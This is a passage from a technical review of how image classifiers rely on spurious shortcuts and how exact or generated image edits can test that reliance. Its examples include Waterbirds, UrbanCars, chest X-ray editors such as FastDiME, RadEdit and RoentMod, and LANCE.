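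$$\hat\lambda_j = \text{average of } \big|\,z(x;\ a_j = y) - z(x;\ a_j \neq y)\,\big| ,$$

where $a_j = y$ means that the shortcut is aligned, $a_j \neq y$ means that it is reversed, and all other shortcuts stay aligned. Reliance was 4.4 for the background and 2.6 for the watermark. A change of 2.6 in the margin multiplies or divides the odds of a label by about 13, and a change of 4.4 by about 81, so the network used both features heavily.

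The jump in errors also follows from these two numbers. For example, a bird might have a margin of 6.0 with both shortcuts aligned. Reversing only the background lowers the margin to 1.6, and reversing only the watermark lowers it to 3.4, so the label is right in both cases. Reversing both lowers the margin by the sum of the two effects, to −1.0, and the label is wrong. Accuracy changes only when the margin crosses zero.

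Reliance has no fixed scale, because doubling all of a network's raw scores doubles its measured reliance without changing any label it assigns. Training can produce such differences by chance. In a pilot experiment with four artificial shortcuts, Alavi measured a reliance of 13.4 on one shortcut in one run and 50 in another. The figures can therefore rank the shortcuts within one network, but a higher figure for another network does not mean that network relies on the shortcut more.

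Alavi repeated the ResNet-50 experiment with six networks, including large transformers trained on far more data. After ordinary training, all six relied on both shortcuts, and their accuracy with both shortcuts reversed ranged from 54.7% to 85.4%. The larger and more extensively trained networks generally did better.

Exact swaps on the two older benchmarks gave similar results. In the table, an irrelevant edit is a mirror flip, a small colour change or a crop.

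| Swap | Predictions that changed | Average change in margin | Largest average change from an irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 13.1% | 5.3 to 5.6 | 1.65 |
| UrbanCars, background | 22.9% | 4.9 to 5.2 | 1.80 |
| UrbanCars, second object | 18.0% | 4.4 to 4.6 | 1.80 |

For Waterbirds, Alavi chose water or land at random for each new background, so about half of the swaps replaced water with water or land with land. Switching between water and land every time would probably have had a larger effect. A background swap also alters far more pixels than a small colour change, so a placebo edit of the same size is a fairer baseline.

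An exact swap can reveal sensitivity that a subgroup comparison misses. One repair method, DFR, refits the last layer of a network on images balanced across the groups. On Waterbirds it brought all four group accuracies to between 92.2% and 94.2%, but swapping the background still changed 8.4% of the predictions. Some changes correct an error while others introduce one, so they can cancel out in a group's accuracy. When Alavi trained the network on images with exactly swapped backgrounds, the worst group's accuracy was 94.0% and a swap changed only 1.5% of the predictions.

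### When several shortcuts support the same answer

The gap between changes in the margin and changes in the label grows with the number of shortcuts. Suppose the core feature adds 1 to the margin and eight aligned shortcuts add 0.5 each. The margin is then

$$1 + 8\times 0.5 = 5 .$$

Reversing one shortcut turns its +0.5 into −0.5, which moves the margin from 5 to 4 and flips nothing. The same is true of each of the other seven, so a tester who reverses them one at a time and counts flips will find no shortcut at all. Reversing all eight gives

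$$1 - 8\times 0.5 = -3 ,$$

and a wrong answer. A test on the margin detects every one of them, because each reversal moves it by 1.

The cat and dog pictures with eight artificial shortcuts closely resemble this example. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. The network scored 99.9% on images where the shortcuts matched the label and 0% when all eight were reversed, yet setting any one shortcut at random changed at most 1.3% of its predictions. The flip-rate test found no shortcuts in three of Alavi's five runs, one shortcut in another, and all eight in the remaining run.

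The margin test found all eight shortcuts in every run, but it took two or three rounds. Alavi's procedure, PEEL, tests every candidate edit, retrains the network with the detected shortcuts set at random, and tests again. It needed more than one round because some networks barely used certain shortcuts until the others had become useless. In most of the runs Alavi checked, for instance, the original network made little use of one shortcut, a faint grating of stripes. A single margin test therefore shows what a network relies on now, but gives little information about what it would use after retraining. After the procedure, accuracy with the worst combination of shortcuts had risen from 0% to 71.2%.

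The flip rate sometimes performs better. One more reversal can change the label of an image in which several other shortcuts are already reversed, and a large enough test set may contain such images. In Alavi's theoretical model with unlimited data and imperfect correlations, the flip-rate test stops only when the core feature can outweigh all the remaining shortcuts together. But real test sets are finite, and in the worked example the margin does not reach zero until at least five shortcuts are reversed. If eight shortcuts are independent and each is aligned 95% of the time, only about one image in 65,000 has that many reversed.

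The margin test has the opposite weakness. If the core feature adds 5 and a single shortcut adds 0.5, the test can detect the shortcut even though reversing it never changes the answer. The model still relies on the shortcut, but that may not matter to users. A tester who can make exact edits should also reverse several suspected features at once and count the errors, to see whether their combined weight is enough to do harm.

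### Why removing one shortcut can make another more harmful

The worked example follows a general rule. Let $s_c$ be the contribution of the core feature and $s_j$ the contribution of shortcut $j$. The margin in favour of the correct label is

$$M = s_c + \sum_{j\ \text{aligned}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{reversed}} s_j ,$$

where the sums include only the shortcuts the model still uses. The answer is right if $M$ is positive.

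Alavi proves this for a simplified linear classifier whose features are independent given the label. Independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, so with unlimited data a feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ contributes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.94 at 95% agreement and 1.39 at 80%. If the core feature agrees with the label less often than the shortcut does, perhaps because it is hard to see or some labels are wrong, the classifier gives the shortcut more weight.

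Deep networks are not linear, so Alavi checked the rule on a simpler version of the cat and dog task with four shortcuts. For each image, Alavi measured the effect of reversing each shortcut alone, then added these effects to predict the result of reversing several. The predicted accuracies were off by 1.0 point on average and accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the measured ones. The rule works best with effects measured on each image, since using each shortcut's average effect instead gave errors of up to 69.8 points.

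Alavi trains a network to ignore a shortcut by setting the shortcut at random in every training image and keeping the label unchanged. The shortcut then no longer predicts the label, and its contribution falls to nearly zero. Randomizing the watermark in Waterbirds-2S raised accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8% on images with both shortcuts reversed. But accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2% on images with a reversed background and an aligned watermark.

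The rule explains both changes. A reliance of 4.4 on the background corresponds to a contribution of plus or minus 2.2, and a reliance of 2.6 on the watermark to plus or minus 1.3. Consider a bird whose core feature contributes 1.5. On the wrong background with a helpful watermark, its margin is

$$1.5 - 2.2 + 1.3 = 0.6 ,$$

which gives the right answer. If the network learns to ignore the watermark and nothing else changes, the margin becomes 1.5 − 2.2 = −0.7, and the answer is wrong. The watermark had been compensating for the background. Now take a clearer bird, whose core feature contributes 2.5, with both shortcuts reversed. Its margin rises from −1.0 to 0.3 when the network ignores the watermark, so it gains from the same training.

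Training the network to ignore the background had a similar side effect. Accuracy on birds with only the watermark reversed fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training it to ignore both shortcuts raised accuracy above 98% on all four combinations. In the theoretical model, learning to ignore another shortcut can lower accuracy on some combinations, but never on the worst one. The network also only needs to ignore enough of the strongest shortcuts for the core feature to outweigh the rest.

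Li and colleagues called this pattern the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. In Alavi's UrbanCars experiments, accuracy after ordinary training fell by 8.3 points when only the background was reversed, 10.1 points when only the second object was, and 61.4 points when both were. The repair method from *Just Train Twice*, which trains a second time with extra weight on images the first network got wrong, reduced the drop in accuracy from reversing the background to 1.2 points but increased the drop from reversing the object to 16.4.

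A wider gap can have two causes. The network may rely on the remaining shortcut no more than before but have lost a feature that compensated for it, as in the watermark example. It may also start using a shortcut it had neglected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can push models towards unknown ones, and Alavi observed this directly. In one run with four shortcuts, changing the grating moved the margin by only 0.08 on average. After the network had learned to ignore the other three, the same change moved it by 2.97. Unlike accuracy alone, measuring the margin before and after retraining can separate these explanations.

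The side effects can be severe. When Alavi made the cat and dog network ignore four of its eight shortcuts, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on images with one or more of the other four reversed. Learning to ignore some shortcuts did not appear to teach the network to ignore shortcuts in general.

The theory predicts that removing an aligned shortcut does no harm if the network already ignores every reversed shortcut in the image. This prediction failed in the four-shortcut experiment, where removing an aligned shortcut under this condition lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average, mostly when Alavi removed the last shortcut. This network was poor at telling cats from dogs by the animals themselves and had relied on the aligned shortcuts to classify difficult pictures correctly. Accuracy can therefore fall after a repair because the model has lost a useful cue, even if no harmful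 shortcut remains.

### Following an exact edit through the network

An exact pair of images can also help show where in a network a feature has its effect. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use pairs from Waterbirds and UrbanCars that differ only in one shortcut. They first measure how far the edit lowers the raw score of the class the model had predicted, which can fall without the label changing. They then run both images through the network. At one layer, they replace the original image's internal values at the shortcut's location with those from the edited image, let the network finish, and record the new score.

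Suppose the score is 8 for the original image and 3 for the edited one. If replacing the values at some layer lowers the score from 8 to 4, the replacement reproduces 80% of the edit's effect. Replacement works well in early layers, because the information about the background is still at the background's location. In later layers, it spreads to other locations. In 86 to 93% of the pairs, there was a depth beyond which replacing the values at the original location no longer had much effect. Half of these pairs reached that depth by about 57 to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the network and image set.

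This matters for the heatmaps in the previous section because Grad-CAM usually uses a late layer, where the cells over the bird may already contain information about the background. If so, a bright area over the bird is weak evidence that the network did not use the background. However, Wang and Lu did not test heatmaps, and their percentages cover only pairs in which the edit had a substantial effect. Their measure also differs from the logit margin. If an edit lowers the scores of both classes by 2, the score of the predicted class falls but the margin stays the same.

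### Limits of exact edits

An edit can be exact in its pixels and still look wrong. A cut-out duck has no reflection in the lake, and the light on it may come from the wrong side. The outline can also be a cue. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) cuts out objects with a hard mask, so every pixel belongs entirely to either the object or the background. This leaves a seam in both images of a pair, but its visibility depends on the background. A white gull stands out much more against a dark forest than against a bright sea, so swapping the scene changes the contrast at the bird's edge even though the bird's own pixels stay the same.

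Removing the background altogether does not solve this, because something has to fill the space. *How Far Is Too Far?* uses plain black, plain white and random noise with a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. Comparing several fills helps show whether a result depends on one of them. Removing the object can also leave clues behind. Xiao and colleagues replaced objects with black rectangles, which still revealed each object's approximate size. A network trained on objects against black backgrounds classified about 23% of these pictures correctly, compared with 11% by guessing.

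Saving an edited image as a JPEG can also make the edit inexact. JPEG compresses pixels in blocks, so changing the background next to a car can slightly alter the car's pixels. Alavi avoided this in UrbanCars by storing the layers losslessly and combining them only when needed. This is a sensible precaution, since Kuturin and colleagues' detector had learned to recognise file formats.

How much these flaws matter depends on the tested model's training data. The networks in Alavi's experiments trained on composites, so their training data included seams and odd lighting. A model trained on ordinary photographs may respond partly to the compositing itself. ImageNet-9 illustrates the problem, since accuracy falls by 13.9 points even when the new background is of the same class as the old one. Photographing the same object in different places avoids the seams but takes far more work.

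Waterbirds shows that a network will use a background that agrees with the label 95% of the time. Because that correlation was planted, the dataset cannot show how strong such correlations are in a hospital's X-rays, or whether a particular medical model uses them. Replacing a lake with a forest also changes the colour, the texture, the horizon and the objects in the scene all at once, and an exact swap measures their combined effect. To find out whether the blue of the water matters, the experimenter would have to make colour a part that can be changed separately.

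Many features cannot be separated from the rest of an image. Alavi could not make exact edits for the hair-colour task because a person's apparent sex is not a separate layer of a photograph. Exact edits were also unavailable for Spawrious, a benchmark of dogs in different surroundings, because it comes without masks. Even an object with a clear outline is hard to remove, since an ordinary photograph does not record what was behind it. Xiao and colleagues filled the gaps in their backgrounds by repeating a strip of the surrounding scene. They avoided generative inpainting because a model trained on many images of insects on flowers might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. When a pacemaker is removed from an X-ray, a repeated strip of nearby tissue would rarely look like a real chest, so testers usually have to accept the risk of inpainting and let a model generate the missing part.

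## Generated edits to small features, mainly in medical images

To remove a pacemaker from an X-ray, an editor has to generate the tissue behind it. Most recent editors do this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes each real image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon .$$

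The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step $t$ increases, so the image gradually disappears into the noise. The network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. To edit an existing image, it adds only part of the noise, which leaves the broad shapes in place, and then steers the removal towards the intended change.

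### How FastDiME removes a pacemaker

FastDiME, the editor that Weng and colleagues built, uses two networks besides the tested model: a diffusion model and a shortcut classifier, which estimates whether an image contains a pacemaker. For X-rays, FastDiME adds 160 steps of noise from a 400-step schedule and then removes it step by step. At each removal step, it calculates a loss with two parts. One part is high while the shortcut classifier detects a pacemaker, and the other grows with the difference from the original image. FastDiME then uses the gradient of the loss to shift the pixels of the next, slightly less noisy image in the direction that lowers the loss.

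The shortcut classifier works poorly on noisy images, so FastDiME first estimates the clean one. Write $x_t^c$ for the noisy image on its way to becoming the edited version, and $\bar\varepsilon$ for the noise that the diffusion model predicts in it. Rearranging the noise formula gives

$$\bar x_t^c=\frac{x_t^c-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\bar\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

DiME, an earlier method, ran a complete denoising process at every step to get a clean image. Editing 1,000 photographs of faces took DiME about 12 hours and FastDiME 46 minutes. FastDiME's faster estimate is an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it is blurred at first and sharpens as the noise decreases.

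Halfway through, when the estimate is sharp enough, FastDiME starts to confine the edit to part of the image. It compares the estimate with the original to get a mask, then puts the original back everywhere outside the mask:

$$M_t=\delta(\bar x_t^c,\,x_0),$$

$$x_t^{c\prime}=M_t\odot x_t^c+(1-M_t)\odot x_t,$$

$$\bar x_t^{c\prime}=M_t\odot \bar x_t^c+(1-M_t)\odot x_0 .$$

The function $\delta$ scales the differences, sets pixels above 0.15 to 1 and the rest to 0, and expands each marked pixel to a square 21 pixels wide, in an X-ray 224 pixels wide. In the second line, $x_t$ is the original with the matching amount of noise, so that the two parts fit together. If a pixel on the pacemaker goes from 0.90 to 0.40 and one on a distant rib goes from 0.60 to 0.57, the differences are 0.50 and 0.03, so the first pixel stays edited and the second goes back to 0.60.

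The mask is based on the editor's changes, so nobody has to outline the pacemaker by hand. But if the editor shrinks the heart as it removes the device, the difference between the two images is large at the edge of the heart, and the mask preserves the error. The method is therefore better at undoing faint, scattered changes than large mistaken ones. On the pacemaker X-rays, masking reduced the average change per pixel by 17%. With squares 5 pixels wide, the reduction was 55%.

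Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MedDiME*, object that the pixels that change most are not always the ones that matter to the classifier. Their editor uses an attribution map as a mask, marking the locations where the shortcut classifier's gradient is largest. In photographs of skin lesions with a ruler in view, edits with this mask changed the ruler classifier's confidence by 0.843 on average, compared with 0.805 for a mask based on pixel differences. For pacemakers, however, the mask includes the top 30% of locations before it is widened, far more than the device covers. If the pacemaker classifier has learned to associate large hearts with pacemakers, the mask may cover the heart too.

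### Why zero is the wrong baseline

Weng and colleagues tested the whole procedure on classifiers whose training data they controlled. In the three training sets, 100%, 75% and 50% of the patients with the disease had the suspected shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut gave no information about the disease. After training a classifier on each set, they used FastDiME to remove the shortcut from test images that had it and add it to those that didn't.

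The table shows the results for pacemakers, where the disease was an enlarged heart, and for chest drains, where it was a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A chest drain is a tube that lets this air out. The last two columns give the output for the edited image minus the output for the original.

| Shortcut | Diseased patients with it | Average absolute change | Average change on removal | Average change on addition |
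|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Chest drain | 75% | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| Chest drain | 50% | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The edits changed the output more when the correlation in training was stronger, as expected if the test measures reliance. The same was true for ruler markings in skin photographs and smiles in photographs of faces.

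Using the pacemaker would not have helped the balanced classifier, yet editing the device changed its output by an average of 0.12 in absolute terms. The signed changes averaged close to zero because the edits raised the output on some images and lowered it on others by similar amounts. Part of the change probably comes from small accidental edits to the rest of the X-ray. The classifier may also respond to the device differently from image to image. A tester who expected zero change from a sound model would have wrongly concluded that this one had learned the shortcut.

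The 0.15 for the 75% classifier seems only slightly higher than 0.12. The signed changes distinguish the two classifiers much better, since removing the pacemaker lowered the output of one by 0.14 and raised the output of the other by 0.01.

Subtracting 0.12 from every result would also be wrong. Suppose an edit disturbs the output by 0.12, up on half of the images and down on the rest. If the pacemaker has no effect, the average absolute change is 0.12. If removing it lowers the output by 0.40, the changes are −0.28 and −0.52, and their average absolute size is 0.40, so the disturbance adds nothing to the average. The baseline helps to judge whether a small absolute change means anything, but the signed change is a better estimate of the size of the effect. An auditor with only one model has no balanced version to compare it with and has to get the baseline from placebo edits.

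The chest-drain figures are low for another reason, probably a limitation of the editor. The most biased drain classifier clearly relied on drains, because its ranking score dropped from 0.98 on images with the training correlation to 0.65 on balanced ones. Adding a drain raised its output by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. In a separate check on images that contained the shortcut, FastDiME's edits lowered or raised the shortcut classifier's confidence by 0.76 on average for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains, so many drains were apparently still detectable after editing.

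Weng and colleagues trace most failed edits to the shortcut classifier, whose guidance stops once its prediction flips, even if the picture has hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues tested removing pacemakers but not adding them, because diffusion models still have trouble generating realistic ones. This may be why, in the table, adding a pacemaker had less effect than removing one.

### Choosing the region in advance

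A tester can avoid relying on a mask that the editor derives from its own changes by choosing the editable region before the edit begins. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) makes the case for doing this in counterfactual explanations. Let $R$ be 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside. Every edited image $x'$ then has to satisfy

$$(1-R)\odot(x'-x)=0 ,$$

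so any change in the tested model's output must come from pixels inside the region. Without this constraint, a change that looks irrelevant could have affected the prediction, and nobody could rule it out.

In one example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of lemons among other fruit as lemons. An unconstrained search for a version labelled as oranges makes small changes to every fruit, so it is hard to tell which changes mattered. When the researchers allowed changes only to the lemons, the editor made them more orange and the label changed. In a picture of two cucumbers, turning one into a zucchini was enough to change the label to zucchini.

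The region to edit can come from a segmentation program that finds an object by name, from an attribution map, or from a person who marks it with a digital brush. For a shortcut test, a person or a segmentation program is better than an attribution map, because the region should be based on the hypothesis, not on the tested model's behaviour.

A changed label isn't evidence of a shortcut just because the edit was confined to a fixed region. The researchers also confined edits to freehand shapes that covered 10 to 20% of the picture and were matched to images at random. These edits still changed the label in 88 to 97% of cases, depending on the animals involved. An editor guided by the tested model's own gradients can change the label by editing almost any part of a picture. In a shortcut test, the guide should be a separate classifier for the shortcut, as in FastDiME, so that edits aren't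 selected for their effect on the tested model.

The size of the edit also matters. The inpainting model behind this work trained on masks covering up to 30% of the image and began to have difficulty at about 40%. A pacemaker covers much less than that. But the editor regenerates everything inside the edited region, including the lung and ribs around the device, and the constraint cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of removing the pacemaker. Drawing the region more tightly reduces this problem but risks leaving part of a wire in the image.

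### Editors that have learned the same correlations

Confining an edit is particularly important in medicine because editors and tested models are often trained on similar hospital data. An editor can therefore learn the same correlation that the tested model is suspected of using, and change both correlated features together.

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed this problem with chest drains. They trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and used it to remove a pneumothorax with a text prompt. The edit also removed the drain, which often appears with a pneumothorax because doctors insert it to treat the condition. Letting a program choose the editable region from the prompt didn't solve the problem, because the regions often included the drain.

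Their own editor, RadEdit, uses two masks. The written request steers the denoising inside the edit mask. RadEdit restores the original image at every step inside the keep mask, which covers the drain. Everywhere else, the diffusion model ignores the request but can make small adjustments to prevent visible seams.

The team used this method to remove the pneumothorax from 628 X-rays while keeping the drain. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax. A classifier trained on data in which the two usually occurred together was right on 93% of the real test images but only 18% of the edited ones. It evidently relied on the drain as a sign of pneumothorax.

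This test reverses FastDiME's by changing the core feature and keeping the shortcut. An unchanged output suggests a shortcut, so a failed edit would look like a shortcut instead of hiding one. If the pneumothorax is still there, a classifier that still reports it is correct. To check the edits, the team trained a second classifier on other data and taught it to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. It was right on 94% of the real images and 82% of the edited ones, so most of the edits must have worked. The 12-point gap could come from failed edits or from the second classifier also relying somewhat on drains.

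They repeated the check with COVID-19 classifiers. The biased classifier was trained on positive and negative cases from different sources. After the team edited out the signs of disease, its accuracy fell from 99% to 5.5%. A classifier trained on cases from a single source scored 74% on the real images and 76% on the edited ones.

The balanced classifiers in Weng and colleagues' experiment can serve the same purpose. The balanced pacemaker classifier had to judge heart size from the heart itself, so its output should have fallen if FastDiME had routinely shrunk the heart while removing the device. Instead, it rose by 0.01. This is good evidence against a large, systematic error, though a classifier with a ranking score of only 0.73 could miss a small one. Removing a smile, however, shifted the balanced age classifier's output by 0.09 in one direction, so the smile edits may have altered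 how old people looked.

Weng and colleagues also built a safeguard into FastDiME by training its medical shortcut classifiers only on patients with the disease. If every training image shows an enlarged heart, the mere presence of one cannot help a classifier recognise a pacemaker, so the classifier's guidance is less likely to alter the heart. The classifier could still use the severity of the disease as a clue, and the diffusion model may have learned correlations of its own.

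Masks help only when the correlated features are in different places, an assumption that Pérez-García and colleagues state. Pacemakers do not fully satisfy it because their wires run into the heart. Masks can also make an edit less effective. Xing and colleagues compared several editors on 1,000 X-rays by adding or removing fluid around the lungs, and judged the results with separate classifiers. SDXL, a general-purpose image generator working from text alone, made the requested change in 78% of cases but preserved the patient's apparent sex in only 68%. RadEdit with a mask preserved apparent sex in 97% but made the requested change in only 57%.

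Some of that difference comes from using a general-purpose generator on X-rays. Xing and colleagues also adapted RadEdit to take the patient's sex, age, fluid status and X-ray view as separate inputs instead of a written description. Without a mask, this version made the change in 68% of cases and preserved apparent sex in 98%. Separate inputs can therefore protect other features to some extent, at least those included as inputs.

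### Regenerating the whole X-ray with RoentMod

RoentMod, Cooke and colleagues' editor, uses no mask. It takes an X-ray and a short request such as "left upper lobe mass", adds noise to a compressed version of the whole image, and then removes the noise guided by the text, so no part of the result is guaranteed to match the original. It is easy to use on a large scale because nobody has to outline the area to edit and each edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card. It also suits findings that spread over much of the chest, such as fluid in the lungs.

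To check the results, the team used RoentMod to make eight versions of each of 100 X-rays without findings, requesting a different finding in each version. A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist each read 400 of the 800 images without knowing which finding was requested. They considered 745 images, or 93%, realistic. Six of the findings were present in 89 to 99% of the images that were supposed to show them. The team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, from the rest of the study.

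The readers saw no genuine X-rays in this first study, which could have made them too generous. In a second study that mixed real and edited images, they judged 487 of the 504 edited images (97%) realistic. But an edited X-ray can look realistic and still contain a change nobody requested, such as an enlarged heart. Computer measures of whether RoentMod preserved the rest of the patient's anatomy gave conflicting results. By one measure, edited X-rays were closer to the originals than real follow-up X-rays of the same patients were, and by another they were further away.

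The team then tested four publicly available models, each of which gives a separate output for every finding. They added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and recorded how the outputs for the other five changed. To compare the models, they converted each output to a percentile among that model's outputs for the whole collection.

In all four models, outputs also rose for findings that the edits were not meant to add. In Ark+, which showed the least evidence of shortcuts overall, adding a lung mass raised the outputs for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, the outputs for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that all four models probably use one disease as a shortcut for another.

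### How much of the rise is an error

That conclusion depends on the edited X-rays not containing the other findings. But RoentMod often adds an enlarged heart when it wasn't asked to. This happens in 35 to 50% of the images for most requests, and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs. A model whose output for an enlarged heart rises may therefore be correct.

Cooke and colleagues report median changes, which gives their results some protection when edits enlarge some of the hearts. If 40% of the images have acquired an enlarged heart, a perfect model's output should rise on those and stay the same on the other 60%, so the median change would be zero and a large median rise would be a real error. This protection is weak when the share is close to 50%, and there is none at 92%. It also depends on every heart being either normal or enlarged. If the editor makes most hearts slightly bigger,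 an accurate model's output could rise on most images even though the readers would still call many of the hearts normal.

Percentiles can also make a small change look large. Hernias are rare, so most of a model's outputs for hernia may be close to zero. An increase from 0.1% to 0.4% could then move an image up the ranking past half of the collection, even though the output is still too low to suggest a hernia.

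The rises in the hernia output are still better evidence of an error than those for an enlarged heart, because the readers found few additions medically unrelated to the request. If adding fluid to the lungs raises the output for hernia, something in the image is misleading the model. The test does not show whether that is the fluid, the enlarged heart that usually came with it, or a trace of the editing process.

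Cooke and colleagues discarded X-rays that the readers had called unrealistic or that had acquired a condition outside the eight in the study. This removed obvious failures, but X-rays that had acquired an enlarged heart stayed in, because that is one of the eight. They also converted the outputs to percentiles, which corrects for models that generally give high or low probabilities but doesn't affect what the images contain.

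They also compared attribution maps before and after the edit. For one of the four models, trained only on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, the maps shifted towards the finding that RoentMod had added rather than towards where the predicted disease would normally appear. This supports their interpretation for that model, because the maps should have shifted towards the heart if an unrequested enlarged heart had been responsible. However, the maps were averages over a few selected pairs of images and could hide exceptions.

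The most relevant check compares the models' outputs with how often the readers saw each finding. If the readers found an enlarged heart in 40% of the images for some request, a typical output of 90% would be a concern, but 40% would not. This check accounts for unrequested findings only on average, so a model could match the average and still be wrong about which images contain the finding. Both ElixrB and Ark+ also tended to report fluid in the lungs regardless of what RoentMod had added, but the readers agreed poorly about this finding, which is hard to judge on an X-ray.

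A side effect of regenerating the image, such as a slight haze that resembles fluid, might produce this uniform response. A placebo edit, which regenerates the image without adding a disease, could test this. RoentMod could make one if given an X-ray that was already normal and the request for a normal chest that Cooke and colleagues used to generate training images, "no acute cardiopulmonary process". Their stress test compared each original only with six versions that had a finding added, so it cannot separate the effect of the disease from the effect of regeneration.

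The team also trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. Its outputs for unrequested findings rose much less, and it did better on real images from other hospitals. On a Spanish collection, its ranking score for hernia was 0.90, compared with 0.78 for the model trained only on the NIH images, and it improved on four of the other five findings. The edited test images cannot explain the improvement on real X-rays, but some of it could come from the 136,000 additional training images rather than from removing shortcuts.

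The new model also picked up a correlation from the editor. Each edited training image had exactly one requested finding, and the model learned to give too low an output for one disease when another was present. Cooke and colleagues had tried to prevent this by labelling the other findings with the rates at which the readers had seen them. Those rates describe a group of images, so they don't identify which X-rays have an enlarged heart. Having a reader label each image would be more useful for both training and the stress test. Researchers could then repeat the test's comparison using only the X-rays in which the requested finding was the only one.

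## Edits requested in words and automated hypothesis tests

FastDiME needs a trained classifier for every shortcut it edits, and training one requires labelled images. An editor that follows written instructions needs only a sentence, such as "make the dog's fur darker". A tester can therefore vary almost any property that has a name, including properties not labelled in any dataset. Language models can write these instructions, so researchers have begun to automate thinking of hypotheses, requesting edits and interpreting the results.

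The editors are usually diffusion models that have learned from examples of pictures before and after an edit. At every denoising step, the editor predicts the noise twice, once with the instruction ($\varepsilon_c$) and once without it ($\varepsilon_\varnothing$), and then scales the difference:

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_\varnothing).$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At 0 the instruction has no effect, and higher values push the picture further towards it. If the prediction for a pixel is 0.26 with the instruction and 0.20 without it, a scale of 5 gives 0.20 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.50. The formula does not limit the change to the dog's fur. As with RoentMod, the whole picture goes through the editor, so the tester has to check afterwards what else has changed.

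### LANCE, an early automatic stress test

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, combined three models to stress-test image classifiers. A captioner described each test photograph. A language model, trained for the task on about 600 examples from GPT-3.5, changed one element of the caption at a time: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (from photograph to painting, for example). A diffusion model then redrew the photograph to match the new caption while keeping the layout close to the original.

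Automatic filters discarded captions where the changed words were too close to the correct label, because turning a dog into a cat should change the classifier's answer. They also discarded pictures where the visible change did not match the change in the caption.

The team took photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers were known to rely on context. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers on the originals and on three altered versions. For the reconstructions, the team ran the photographs through the editor with their captions unchanged. For the random edits, a simpler program replaced one word of the caption without aiming at a particular kind of change.

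| Classifier | Originals | Reconstructions | Random word edits | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The reconstructions show that passing a photograph through the editor does little harm on its own. But they are a weak placebo edit because they alter the pictures much less than a real edit does. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, where 0 means no difference, the reconstructions scored 13.6 and the LANCE edits 55.4. The random edits scored 51.6, so they are a better comparison. They lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.0 point, while the LANCE edits lowered it by 5.8. CLIP's accuracy fell by 6.1 points with the random edits and 8.0 with the LANCE edits, so most of its loss may have little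 to do with the choice of edit.

Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from edits that made the original label wrong, such as one that turned a typewriter into a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar". Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited pictures and considered the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the label was wrong for the other 5%, a classifier that is right 80% of the time would lose about 4 points without making any new mistakes. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 pictures, but 4 points is a large part of a 5.8-point drop.

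Background edits affected the classifiers' confidence the most, but raters also found them the least successful, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. Other edits introduced stereotypes. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the editor also changed the person's apparent sex and added muscles, so any of these three changes could have caused a change in the output.

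A drop in accuracy over five kinds of edit does not identify a shortcut. To get closer to identifying one, Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar word changes within a class and looked for the groups that changed the classifier's confidence most. ResNet-50 was sensitive to the dogs' breed when recognising a dog sled. Replacing huskies with schnauzers could make it miss the sled, perhaps because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training photographs.

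### Gradual edits and the property gradient

A single edit compares two states of a feature, but many features have states in between. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, a paper for the 2026 computer vision conference WACV, Penzel and Denzler raise the guidance scale in small steps. This produces a series of pictures in which, for example, a dog's fur gets steadily darker. They run the tested model on each picture and plot the outputs as a curve.

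To summarise the curve in one number, they average its steepness. With $I_x$ for the picture at step $x$, $f$ for the tested model's output and $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of steps, the expected property gradient magnitude is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_X f|\big]=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\big|\nabla_x f(I_x)\big| .$$

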